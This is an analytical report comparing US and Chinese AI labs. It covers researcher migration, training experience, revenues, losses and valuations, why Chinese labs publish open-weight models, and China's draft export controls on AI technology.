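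In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China. The Trump administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. A rich lab could pay that for someone it badly wanted, but many start-ups and universities could not.

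These measures mostly affect people who have not yet arrived, which fits the evidence that established researchers stay in the US while more new graduates never leave China. The damage to US labs would take years to appear, because a student turned away in 2026 might not have finished a doctorate until 2031 or later. Ma wants the US government to revoke the proclamation because American AI depends heavily on Chinese talent.

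To attract researchers, China's state-run Qiming Plan offers salaries above 700,000 yuan ($100,000), research grants and help with housing. China has also introduced a visa to make entry easier for scientists, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). So far China has mainly persuaded Chinese researchers to stay or return. For every researcher with an American first degree working in China, 30 with Chinese first degrees work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

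China has also reportedly restricted foreign travel by some people in its AI industry. In early 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Neither report showed how many people this affected. Such limits make it harder for US labs to recruit in China, but they might also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning if they fear being unable to leave again.

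### Is talent holding Chinese labs back?

Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues that people who never left China are building its frontier AI. This is mostly right about DeepSeek but overstated for the industry as a whole. Moonshot's founder earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh, and ByteDance and Tencent both hired research leaders from US labs. Still, China awarded about 1.7 million science and engineering bachelor's degrees in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, so a Chinese lab that needs a few hundred good researchers should be able to find them.

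China's AI workforce may lack experience more than ability. In a very large training run, chips fail, numbers overflow and the model can suddenly get worse. Engineers learn to handle these problems mainly by working on such runs. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 33 times as much compute to train Grok 4 in 2025 as Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. If that gap is typical of the largest runs in each country, few engineers in China have managed a run as large as the biggest US ones. Liang said in his July 2024 interview that the world's 50 best people in the field might not be in China yet, but he hoped DeepSeek could train its own.

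DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint while pretraining V3, and Moonshot has since trained K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Both teams seem to have the skill to run the training they have the resources for. The reported causes of Z.ai's trouble with GLM-5.5 were safeguards against distillation and a loss of computing power, though the trouble could also be a sign of inexperience at a larger scale.

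Chips probably constrain China's AI industry more than talent does. At AGI-Next, Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave the US advantage in computing power as his main reason for pessimism about China's chances. Yao did ask for more people who would take risks on unproven ideas, but researchers with little computing power have good reason to stick to safe ones. DeepSeek does seem short of staff, since Liang said about half of his core researchers were labelling data, but it can fix that by hiring. Experience with very large training runs is harder to get, and the US rule on overseas data centres could make it scarcer by denying Chinese engineers some of the clusters where they would have gained it.

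## How do the two industries compare as businesses?

US labs earn far more than Chinese ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than 40 times that of Z.ai, which had the highest published revenue of the independent Chinese labs. But Chinese labs' revenue is growing very fast from a small base, and investors have been paying more per dollar of revenue for them than for US labs. Almost all of these labs still lose money.

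### Revenue, losses and valuations

The best figures are for Anthropic, Z.ai and MiniMax, because companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts. Anthropic added its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) summarises them. Z.ai and MiniMax filed half-year results in Hong Kong. The fullest reports on those results are *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) for Z.ai and *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (卜, 2026) for MiniMax.

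OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek are private, so their figures come from the press. OpenAI's revenue figure comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, via *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its loss figure comes from the *Financial Times*, via *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

| Company | Revenue | Growth | Loss | Valuation |
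|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion in Q3 2026 (press) | From $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025 (press) | Operating loss of $13.5 billion in a quarter (press) | $852 billion in March (press) |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion in Q3 2026 (filing) | First-half revenue 13.5 times that of a year earlier (filing) | Operating loss of $567 million in Q3 (filing) | About $1.7 trillion on 19 November (share price) |
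| Z.ai | 954 million yuan ($141 million) in the first half (filing); $1.6 billion annualized in August (company) | First-half revenue 5 times that of a year earlier (filing) | Operating loss of 2.15 billion yuan ($318 million) in the first half (filing) | $71 billion on 31 August (share price) |
| MiniMax | $117 million in the first half (filing); $800 million annualized in August (company) | First-half revenue 3.8 times that of a year earlier (filing) | Net loss of $358 million in the first half (filing) | HK$314 a share on 27 August |
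| Moonshot | More than $300 million annualized in June (press) | Tripled between March and June (press) | Not published | $35 billion in July; then sought $50 billion (press) |
| DeepSeek | 475 million yuan ($71 million) from January to July (press) | Already about 10 times the total for 2025 (press) | Not published | $59 billion sought in June (press) |

Auditors normally check a company's annual accounts, but the half-year and quarterly figures in filings usually don't get a full audit, although investors can sue over false ones. The only audited figures for OpenAI are in leaked documents. The table leaves out labs that belong to larger companies, such as Google, Alibaba and ByteDance, because those companies don't separately report what their models earn.

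Net losses can be misleading in this comparison. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its revenue (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Most of the loss was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares, and as the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed them. In the first half alone, this charge was $72.4 billion, while the operating loss was $693 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

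Reported figures for OpenAI's 2025 loss differ for a similar reason. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) uses audited documents and gives a loss of about $38.5 billion. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026) gives $21 billion, which is the operating loss, since OpenAI had $13 billion of revenue and spent $34 billion.

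By that measure, Anthropic spent about $1.03 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter and OpenAI spent about $2.35. Z.ai spent 3.25 yuan for every yuan it earned in the first half of the year.

### What investors pay for a dollar of revenue

Annualized revenue makes it possible to compare a quarter with a month. Z.ai multiplied its August revenue by 12, and August is the middle month of the quarter Anthropic reported, so the two periods match well:

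$17.0 billion × 4 = $68 billion

$68 billion / $1.6 billion ≈ 43

The comparison with OpenAI gives a ratio of 25. Anthropic estimated in its filing that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. Over nine months, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than Z.ai would earn in a full year at its August pace.

Anthropic's valuation needs a short calculation too. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion when its shares reached $114.99. They closed just above $97, which makes the company worth about $1.7 trillion. Z.ai's market value on 31 August was HK$556.4 billion, or about $71 billion. Dividing each by annualized revenue gives:

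Anthropic: $1.7 trillion / $68 billion = 25

Z.ai: $71 billion / $1.6 billion ≈ 44

Both multiples are very high. Investors seem to expect Z.ai's revenue to grow faster than Anthropic's, or a larger share of it to become profit. For Z.ai's multiple to fall to Anthropic's without a drop in its share price, its revenue would have to grow by a factor about 1.8 times as large as Anthropic's.

Z.ai's annualized revenue rose 60% between early July and August. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by roughly 45% from the second quarter to the third, an estimate based on the profit margins it disclosed for the first half. This was slower than before, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

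But Z.ai's share price is an unreliable guide to what investors expect. 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) (roughly, "Revenue up fourfold, 2 billion lost: Zhipu hasn't proved itself yet") traces it from HK$116.20 at the January listing to a peak of HK$2,980 on 22 June and down to HK$1,195 at the end of August. At the peak, the company was worth about 170 times its annualized revenue. That multiple fell by about three quarters over the next ten weeks, as the share price dropped and revenue rose sharply. Scarcity probably explains part of the original price, because investors who wanted shares in a Chinese company that mainly sold AI models had few options besides Z.ai and MiniMax.

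Private investors have paid even more relative to revenue. Moonshot's target valuation of $50 billion was over 160 times its annualized revenue in June, although that revenue figure predates Kimi K3 and sales must have risen since. DeepSeek wanted a valuation of $59 billion (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*), which was nearly 500 times its revenue. Liang had told DeepSeek's investors that research would come before profit, so current sales were hardly their reason for investing.

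### Why similar models earn less in China

Price wars are one reason. In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan per million tokens of input, far below the usual price. Within weeks ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu cut their own prices. Alibaba cut the price of one model by up to 97%, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. These companies earn their money from advertising, shopping, games and cloud computing, so unlike a start-up, they can sell access to models at a loss for years.

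The same companies give away chatbots such as Doubao, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao. Around the Lunar New Year in 2026, Alibaba also set aside 3 billion yuan for gifts and discounts to attract people to its Qwen app, about three times what Z.ai earned in the first half of the year. An independent lab would struggle to sell a $20-a-month chatbot subscription like ChatGPT's to people who can get gifts and discounts for trying a free rival.

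Chinese businesses also spend less on software. At AGI-Next, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said China needed a market where businesses pay properly for it. Wages explain some of the difference. The median US software developer earns about $133,000 a year, while average pay in China's information technology sector is around 240,000 yuan, or $35,000. A tool that saves a tenth of a programmer's time is therefore worth about $13,000 a year to an American employer and $3,500 to a Chinese one.

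Large Chinese customers that do pay have often wanted custom projects. A bank or state-owned company that wants to keep its data in-house pays the lab once to install a model on the customer's servers and send engineers to adapt it. These projects accounted for 84.8% of Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025. They were profitable, with a higher gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) than its API. But each new contract needs more engineers, and the customer has no particular reason to pay again after the installation.

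Chinese models are also weakest at the long programming tasks that companies pay the most for, so a Chinese lab can lose the most valuable customers even if its models are good enough for most questions.

### What changed in 2026

Within a year, custom installations fell to 13.5% of Z.ai's revenue, while its API and subscription platform rose to 86.5%. Most of the growth came from programming, because coding agents read and write many tokens. According to 李, customers used more than 40 times as many tokens by late August as at the start of the year, even though Z.ai's average API price had doubled. Z.ai also raised the price of its coding subscription.

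Chinese labs can evidently charge more for a model that does something customers couldn't get done before. Yicai reports that Liu Debing, Z.ai's chairman, told analysts he expects the price of any given level of ability to keep falling, but expects models that can do new kinds of tasks to keep some pricing power. Z.ai sells its smaller GLM-5.3-Flash for about a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2.

The improvement in profitability is harder to judge. Z.ai says its cost per token fell by about 80% from the start of the year. If its prices also doubled, an API business that broke even in January should have had a gross margin of about 90% by August. The actual margin for the first half was 24.6%, up from slightly below zero a year earlier. Either most of the improvement came late, or the averages mix cheap and expensive tokens in different proportions. The second-half results should show which explanation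 is right.

Z.ai still spends far more on research than it earns from sales. In the first half, its gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan while its research spending rose by 540 million. At a 24.6% margin, covering its research spending at the time would take about $2.5 billion in annualized revenue, around 60% more than it had in August. It could plausibly reach that soon, but its research budget will surely have grown by then.

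MiniMax has also shifted toward business customers. Its consumer products, such as the video generator Hailuo, brought in 70% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, but a year later sales to businesses and developers made up 63%. Its annualized revenue reached $800 million in August, according to 财新网's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). However, its gross margin was only 17.9%, and it spent two and a half times its revenue on research alone.

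Foreign customers have helped, since they tend to be more used to paying for subscriptions. MiniMax earned 60.8% of its first-half revenue outside mainland China, down from 71.8% a year earlier. The share fell because sales at home grew even faster than sales abroad, which may mean that Chinese customers are becoming more willing to pay. Moonshot's head of enterprise sales said in a speech that its number of paying overseas users had risen 400%, but did not say over what period (李, 2026, *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*).

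### Where the money comes from

Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The count mostly covers money that investors put into private companies. It leaves out most of what the Chinese state invests and what Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance spend on their own models and data centres.

Both omissions make China look weaker than it is, but not by enough to change the overall comparison. Economists who traced Chinese government venture funds estimated that the funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or about $8 billion a year. Even if the state now invests twice as much, the total would still be a tenth of the US figure. The count also leaves out the big US technology companies' own spending, which is several times that of their Chinese counterparts.

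Chinese labs raised much more in 2026 than in 2025, but US labs raised even more. DeepSeek's two funding rounds brought in over 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion), nearly twice China's total for 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing.

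### Why Chinese labs listed early

Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares to the public in January 2026, ten months before Anthropic and at least a year before OpenAI, which plans to list in 2027. Both Chinese companies were much smaller. MiniMax had revenue of $79 million in 2025, compared with $4.6 billion for Anthropic.

They listed early mainly because they had few other ways to raise large sums. No private investor in China was offering a start-up tens of billions of dollars in 2025, and since January of that year a US Treasury rule has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. Many Chinese venture funds also have contracts that let them demand their money back if a company doesn't list by an agreed date. Hong Kong had relaxed its rules in 2023 to let loss-making technology companies list.

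Z.ai benefited six months later, in July, when it sold new shares at HK$1,588 each. It raised HK$31.4 billion, about $4 billion, while increasing its number of shares by only around 4%. That would pay for more than six years of research at its first-half spending rate. A private company could not have taken advantage of a rise in its valuation so quickly. But public investors can change their minds just as fast, and anyone who bought in July had lost a quarter of their money by the end of August.

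### Who uses the products

ChatGPT has a far larger audience than any Chinese chatbot. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, of whom about 50 million paid. Doubao, the most popular Chinese app, reportedly passed 100 million daily users at the end of 2025. Weekly and daily figures are not directly comparable. The two apps also hardly compete, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China and Doubao's users are nearly all Chinese.

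The two countries differ less in domestic use than in revenue. A government-run internet research centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in China in June 2025, 36.5% of the population. In a Pew survey that year, 34% of US adults said they had used ChatGPT. The Chinese figure covers every app and all ages, so Americans were probably somewhat ahead, but this gap is far smaller than the one in revenue. Chinese labs' main problem is therefore turning users into paying customers.

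Revenue is evidence that US businesses use AI more heavily, since companies buy most of what Anthropic sells. OpenAI says its annualized revenue from businesses has doubled. Surveys are less helpful because a firm where one person uses a chatbot and a firm that has automated half its programming can both report using AI.

China may lead in factories and devices. Its manufacturers installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total and over eight times as many as the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Chinese companies also made most of the roughly 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025. That February, the carmaker BYD began including driver-assistance software in nearly all its models, even one that costs less than $10,000, while Tesla charges a monthly fee for its most advanced version.

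These figures are better evidence of China's strength in manufacturing than of a lead in AI. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and don't use a large model, and many humanoid robots go to laboratories and exhibitions. The United States also leads in at least one important use of AI in machines, robotaxis. By early 2026, Google's sister company Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week, compared with Baidu's 250,000. AI that is included in the price of a car or phone also brings little revenue to the lab that trained the model.

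### Is heavy US spending a sign of maturity or of risk?

Anthropic has the best case for maturity. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026, and it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It returned to a loss in the third quarter after spending $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice. It needed the extra chips because it had more customers than it could otherwise serve, which puts it in a much better position than a company that can't find customers.

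Anthropic has also promised to buy $895.4 billion of computing in the coming years, equal to about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Spread over ten years, the bill would be about $90 billion a year, more than its current annualized revenue, so it needs its sales to keep growing quickly. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) makes a similar point, that the company's commitments are booming along with its business.

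Anthropic also depends on a small group of companies. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and nearly half comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. If Anthropic grew more slowly than planned, Amazon and Google could earn less from marketplace sales and computing power while their shares in Anthropic lost value.

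OpenAI's position is riskier because it can afford its losses only as long as investors keep funding them. It expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, so the $122 billion it raised in March would last less than three years at that rate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) gives unverified projections that OpenAI will use another $40 billion in 2027, and says the company may seek up to $20 billion more from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

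Debt spreads the risk beyond the labs. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and arranged about $27 billion more, mostly debt, through a partnership that is building a data centre in Louisiana. Meta's advertising profits can cover the interest even if its AI earns nothing, but a company that builds data centres for one or two labs has no such profits to draw on. Tencent has doubled its capital spending, and its executives say that at worst they could rent the equipment out through its cloud business. That works for one company, but rents would collapse if many companies had spare data centres at once.

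Chinese labs have less money at risk because nobody has offered them as much, and export controls limit the chips they can buy. Z.ai and MiniMax lose more per dollar of revenue than OpenAI does, so the Chinese labs' lower spending is not a sign of sounder finances. The heavy US spending is a sign of maturity to the extent that customers are already paying for it, which is largely true of Anthropic and much less true of OpenAI. Investors also seem unsure, since the main US indexes fell to their lowest level in seven months on worries about AI the same day Anthropic's shares rose 17%.

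## Why do Chinese companies publish their models when most US labs do not?

Chinese labs publish their models mainly because they are behind US labs and short of computing power. Free models bring them developers, publicity and foreign users who would never send data to a server in China. OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money by selling access to their best models, so publishing those models would cost them far more. Both countries have exceptions, so a company's business probably matters more than its nationality.

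### Who publishes what

| Company | An open-weight model | Its licence | A closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | MIT | |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | MIT with an extra condition | |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3-Max |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | Apache 2.0 | ERNIE 5.0 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | Apache 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | Meta's own | |
| Amazon | Ergo | Amazon's own | Nova |

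The MIT and Apache licences let anyone use, change and sell a model, and require little more than a copyright notice. Moonshot adds the condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2". Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. NVIDIA (2026), which publishes models that run on its chips, allows commercial use and claims no rights over the models' output.

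Z.ai and MiniMax also publish models, while ByteDance has not published the flagship models behind its Doubao chatbot. Anthropic has never published a Claude model.

Chinese companies stand out because they publish models close to their best, but US organisations have still released more open models overall. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) uses Epoch AI's database to count 622 US open models and 337 Chinese ones by the end of 2025. The Chinese total had grown tenfold since 2022, from 32, but the United States added more models over those years (409, against 305 for China).

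Amazon came closest to doing the same in the United States when it released Ergo on 1 December 2026. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers had asked for an open-weight model from a US provider. Amazon (2026) found Ergo better than every other open model it tried on three private tests based on its own work. But Amazon's own figures also show that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of nine public benchmarks. Raschka puts the best US open model about three months behind the best Chinese one.

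### What a company gains by giving a model away

A bank in Frankfurt may refuse to send customer records to DeepSeek's servers, but it can download V4-Pro and run it on its own computers, so DeepSeek doesn't see the records. Some customers will still reject the model, because running it themselves does not remove political censorship from its answers or make it harder to misuse.

Publishing also helps a lab that is short of chips, such as Moonshot, because cloud companies with plenty of chips can run its published models for their own customers. The November US rule on overseas data centres makes this more useful, since the rule does not seem to cover an American cloud company serving Kimi to American customers.

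However, Moonshot may earn nothing from those customers. Any host can offer the same model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. The usual answer, which Brookings describes, is to give the model away and charge for integration and support. This suits Alibaba, which has a cloud business, better than a start-up that mainly sells access to its models.

The same reasoning explains most of the American exceptions. Nvidia sells chips, Amazon sells cloud computing and Meta sells advertising, so all three can profit from a free model. A lab whose main product is the model has much more to lose by giving it away. Luong adds that US labs' advantage comes partly from training know-how, which they guard as a trade secret. Some US labs also have safety reasons for not publishing, since a developer can't recall published weights.

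Liang Wenfeng gave different reasons in his July 2024 interview: a closed model protects a company only temporarily, engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work, and publishing earns respect. Even the less commercial reasons benefit DeepSeek, because respect helps it hire.

The Chinese government encourages openness too. Its 2017 national AI plan promoted open-source platforms, and Luong reports that Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each invested millions in open-source AI. But Baidu's history suggests that competition matters more. Robin Li argued publicly for closed models in 2024, when official policy already favoured open ones. Baidu changed its approach only after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. It published ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025 but later kept ERNIE 5.0 closed.

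### Do outside users make the models better?

Luong wrote *Two Loops* for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the congressional advisory body that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. She argues that openness gives China an advantage that grows with use. In the first loop, a lab publishes a model, outsiders adapt it, other labs build on their work, and the better models attract more users. In the second, factories and robot makers use cheap open models, collect real-world data and use it to improve the next models.

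Luong's best examples of the first loop show that sharing models helps, but mostly helps other companies. DeepSeek trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen to reason and says it outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance adapted another Qwen model to write descriptions of videos. In both cases, Alibaba did the expensive early work and a competitor got a useful model out of it. To complete the loop, the competitors' work would have to help Alibaba build a better Qwen. That may have happened, but Luong doesn't show that it did.

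Labs get less feedback from open models than from closed ones, because a model running on somebody else's computer normally sends no data back to the lab that trained it. OpenAI and Anthropic can see where their products fail, subject to their privacy rules, but Alibaba learns little from a company that runs Qwen privately.

Labs that publish their models get some help from outsiders. Programmers write software that runs the models faster, as SGLang's developers did with Moonshot's 4-bit method, and researchers find faults and publish fixes. This saves a small team work, though US labs can also read much of what these outsiders produce.

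Meta's experience also weakens the theory that wide use reliably leads to better models. Llama had the largest following of any open model in 2024, and by Raschka's measure Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best closed model at its release. If the theory were right, Meta should have been hard to catch, but Alibaba overtook it.

The second loop is more plausible for manufacturing than for the race to build the best general model. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI trained on camera data improved quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan a year. The factory's owner has good reason to keep such data private, and pictures of faulty parts would do little to help DeepSeek's next model write software. Luong also quotes Z.ai's Tang Jie, who complained in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered".

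Her claim that chip controls do little to stop this kind of progress is better supported. Adapting a small model for one job takes few chips, and Nvidia researchers she cites estimate that small models can cost 10 to 30 times less to run than the largest ones. China could therefore benefit a lot from AI in its factories while its best models stay months behind.

### How widely do people use Chinese models?

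Luong reports that Chinese models overtook US ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025. By December, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, more than of any other model family. Seven of that month's ten most downloaded models with more than 3 billion parameters were Chinese.

ByteDance's video-captioning model was the most popular of all, though few people outside the field have heard of it. A few companies captioning huge numbers of videos could account for much of that total.

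Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so a server that fetches a model each time it restarts can add hundreds of downloads, while a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million people. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so the count also misses many users there. Counting derivatives has similar problems, because Luong's counts include compressed copies and merged models, which may involve no new training. The number of tokens people process with each model would be a better measure, but nobody can count the tokens processed on private servers.

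A widely repeated claim is that 80% of US start-ups build on Chinese models. Luong attributes the figure to a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and calls it a rough estimate. It seems to come from Martin Casado, who was talking only about start-ups that use open models. If a quarter of start-ups used open models and 80% of those chose Chinese ones, 20% of all start-ups would be using Chinese models.

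Named customers are better evidence, though there are fewer of them. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap". Other companies have a reason to follow as their AI bills rise. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months.

Brookings finds that developers from Japan to Africa are building on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. In Singapore, a government-backed programme built a 2025 version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, after basing earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Projects like this can give a Chinese lab influence in a country where it has hardly any paying customers.

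### Will Chinese labs keep publishing their best models?

Some Chinese companies have already held models back. Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max in 2025 without publishing it, although a later flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, does have an open version. Moonshot publishes its best models after a short delay. Kimi K3.1 Pro was on sale by 23 October 2026, and Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so for about two weeks customers could get it only from Moonshot or its partners.

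DeepSeek has made the clearest commitment to releasing open models. Liang told prospective investors in May that the company would continue to do so, according to The Next Web. But DeepSeek now has outside shareholders and plans to go public, and it will give up more by publishing its models as they become more valuable.

The government could also change the labs' plans. In June 2026, officials began discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable models in China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that companies warned tight controls would limit adoption abroad.

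### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports, and required companies to register such exports straight away (商务部, 2026). The proposal was fairly mild towards open models because it exempts technology that is already public through open release or academic papers.

A large model would face restrictions if it met any one of three conditions, which Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, lists:

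- More than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.
- More than 2 trillion parameters.
- Capability in the world's top ten.

The compute limit is high for Chinese labs. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so by the usual rule of thumb its pretraining would have reached the limit only with about 160 trillion tokens of text:

10²⁶ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴

DeepSeek used less than a tenth of that for V3, so size and ranking are likely to matter more. According to the magazine 南风窗 (*South Reviews*), Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro is smaller but ranks in the top ten. Of the four, only ERNIE 5.0 can't use the exemption, because Baidu never published the model.

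Future open releases do not get the same exemption. Companies would need a licence, though the commerce ministry's spokesperson said they would get it automatically, almost as soon as they applied. The draft does not restrict ordinary access through apps and APIs. A lab would need permission to install an unpublished, restricted model in a foreign customer's data centre, so on paper it would be easier to publish such a model than to sell a private copy abroad.

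Although approval is automatic, officials could later start refusing it. They might refuse models that are good at hacking, because the draft bans exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restricts technology for finding software flaws. So far they have reportedly approved DeepSeek and MiniMax. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said within a week that both companies had registered and could release open models and license them overseas, but neither immediately confirmed this to Reuters.

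The draft is also a response to companies that move abroad. Manus, a start-up that made a popular AI agent, moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. The new registration rules cover any transfer of ownership of a listed technology to a foreign company, so regulators would learn of a similar deal earlier.

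### What Washington could restrict

US officials have also been considering whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) lists this as one of three difficult questions facing Washington in July. Senator Josh Hawley went further in January 2025 with a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China, but Congress has not passed it.

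A ban on government use would be fairly easy to enforce, since agencies know what they buy, but a general ban would be much harder. Thousands of people already have copies of Qwen and DeepSeek models, and a start-up can adapt one, rename it and run it on its own computers. Officials could put more pressure on Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, but this would raise costs for the American businesses that use these models.

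The US could also sanction the labs themselves. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry said in October it firmly opposed such sanctions. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its export blacklist in January 2025, which made it harder for the company to buy US technology but did not stop Americans from downloading its models.

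Better American alternatives might reduce the use of Chinese models more than a ban would. President Trump's AI Action Plan supports open models, and Amazon's Ergo gives cautious companies a capable US one. Amazon says that on one of its private tests, Ergo costs about 10% less per task than Kimi K3.1 Pro and takes two thirds of the time. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) warns of trade-offs in Ergo's performance and licence.

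### Is openness a principle?

For most of these companies, publishing models looks like a strategy. Alibaba and Baidu have published some models and kept others closed as it suited them. OpenAI did something similar years earlier, when it published GPT-2 in full in 2019, then kept GPT-3 closed and sold access to it. Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a real preference or an adaptation to necessity.

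DeepSeek is the company most plausibly acting on principle. Besides its weights, it publishes detailed accounts of its methods, which help competitors in both countries but do little to attract ordinary customers. Liang also kept his commitment to openness while asking investors for billions of dollars, though promising to close the models might have reassured them more easily.

Whether a lab publishes its models is a poor guide to whether it wants AGI. DeepSeek publishes its models and names AGI as its purpose, while Baidu has kept its flagship closed and its founder shows little interest in AGI. Publishing might be a better guide to what a lab would do with AGI, but no Chinese lab, including DeepSeek, has ever had to choose between publishing and keeping a lead over everyone else. The US labs that have led since ChatGPT came out have all kept their best models closed.
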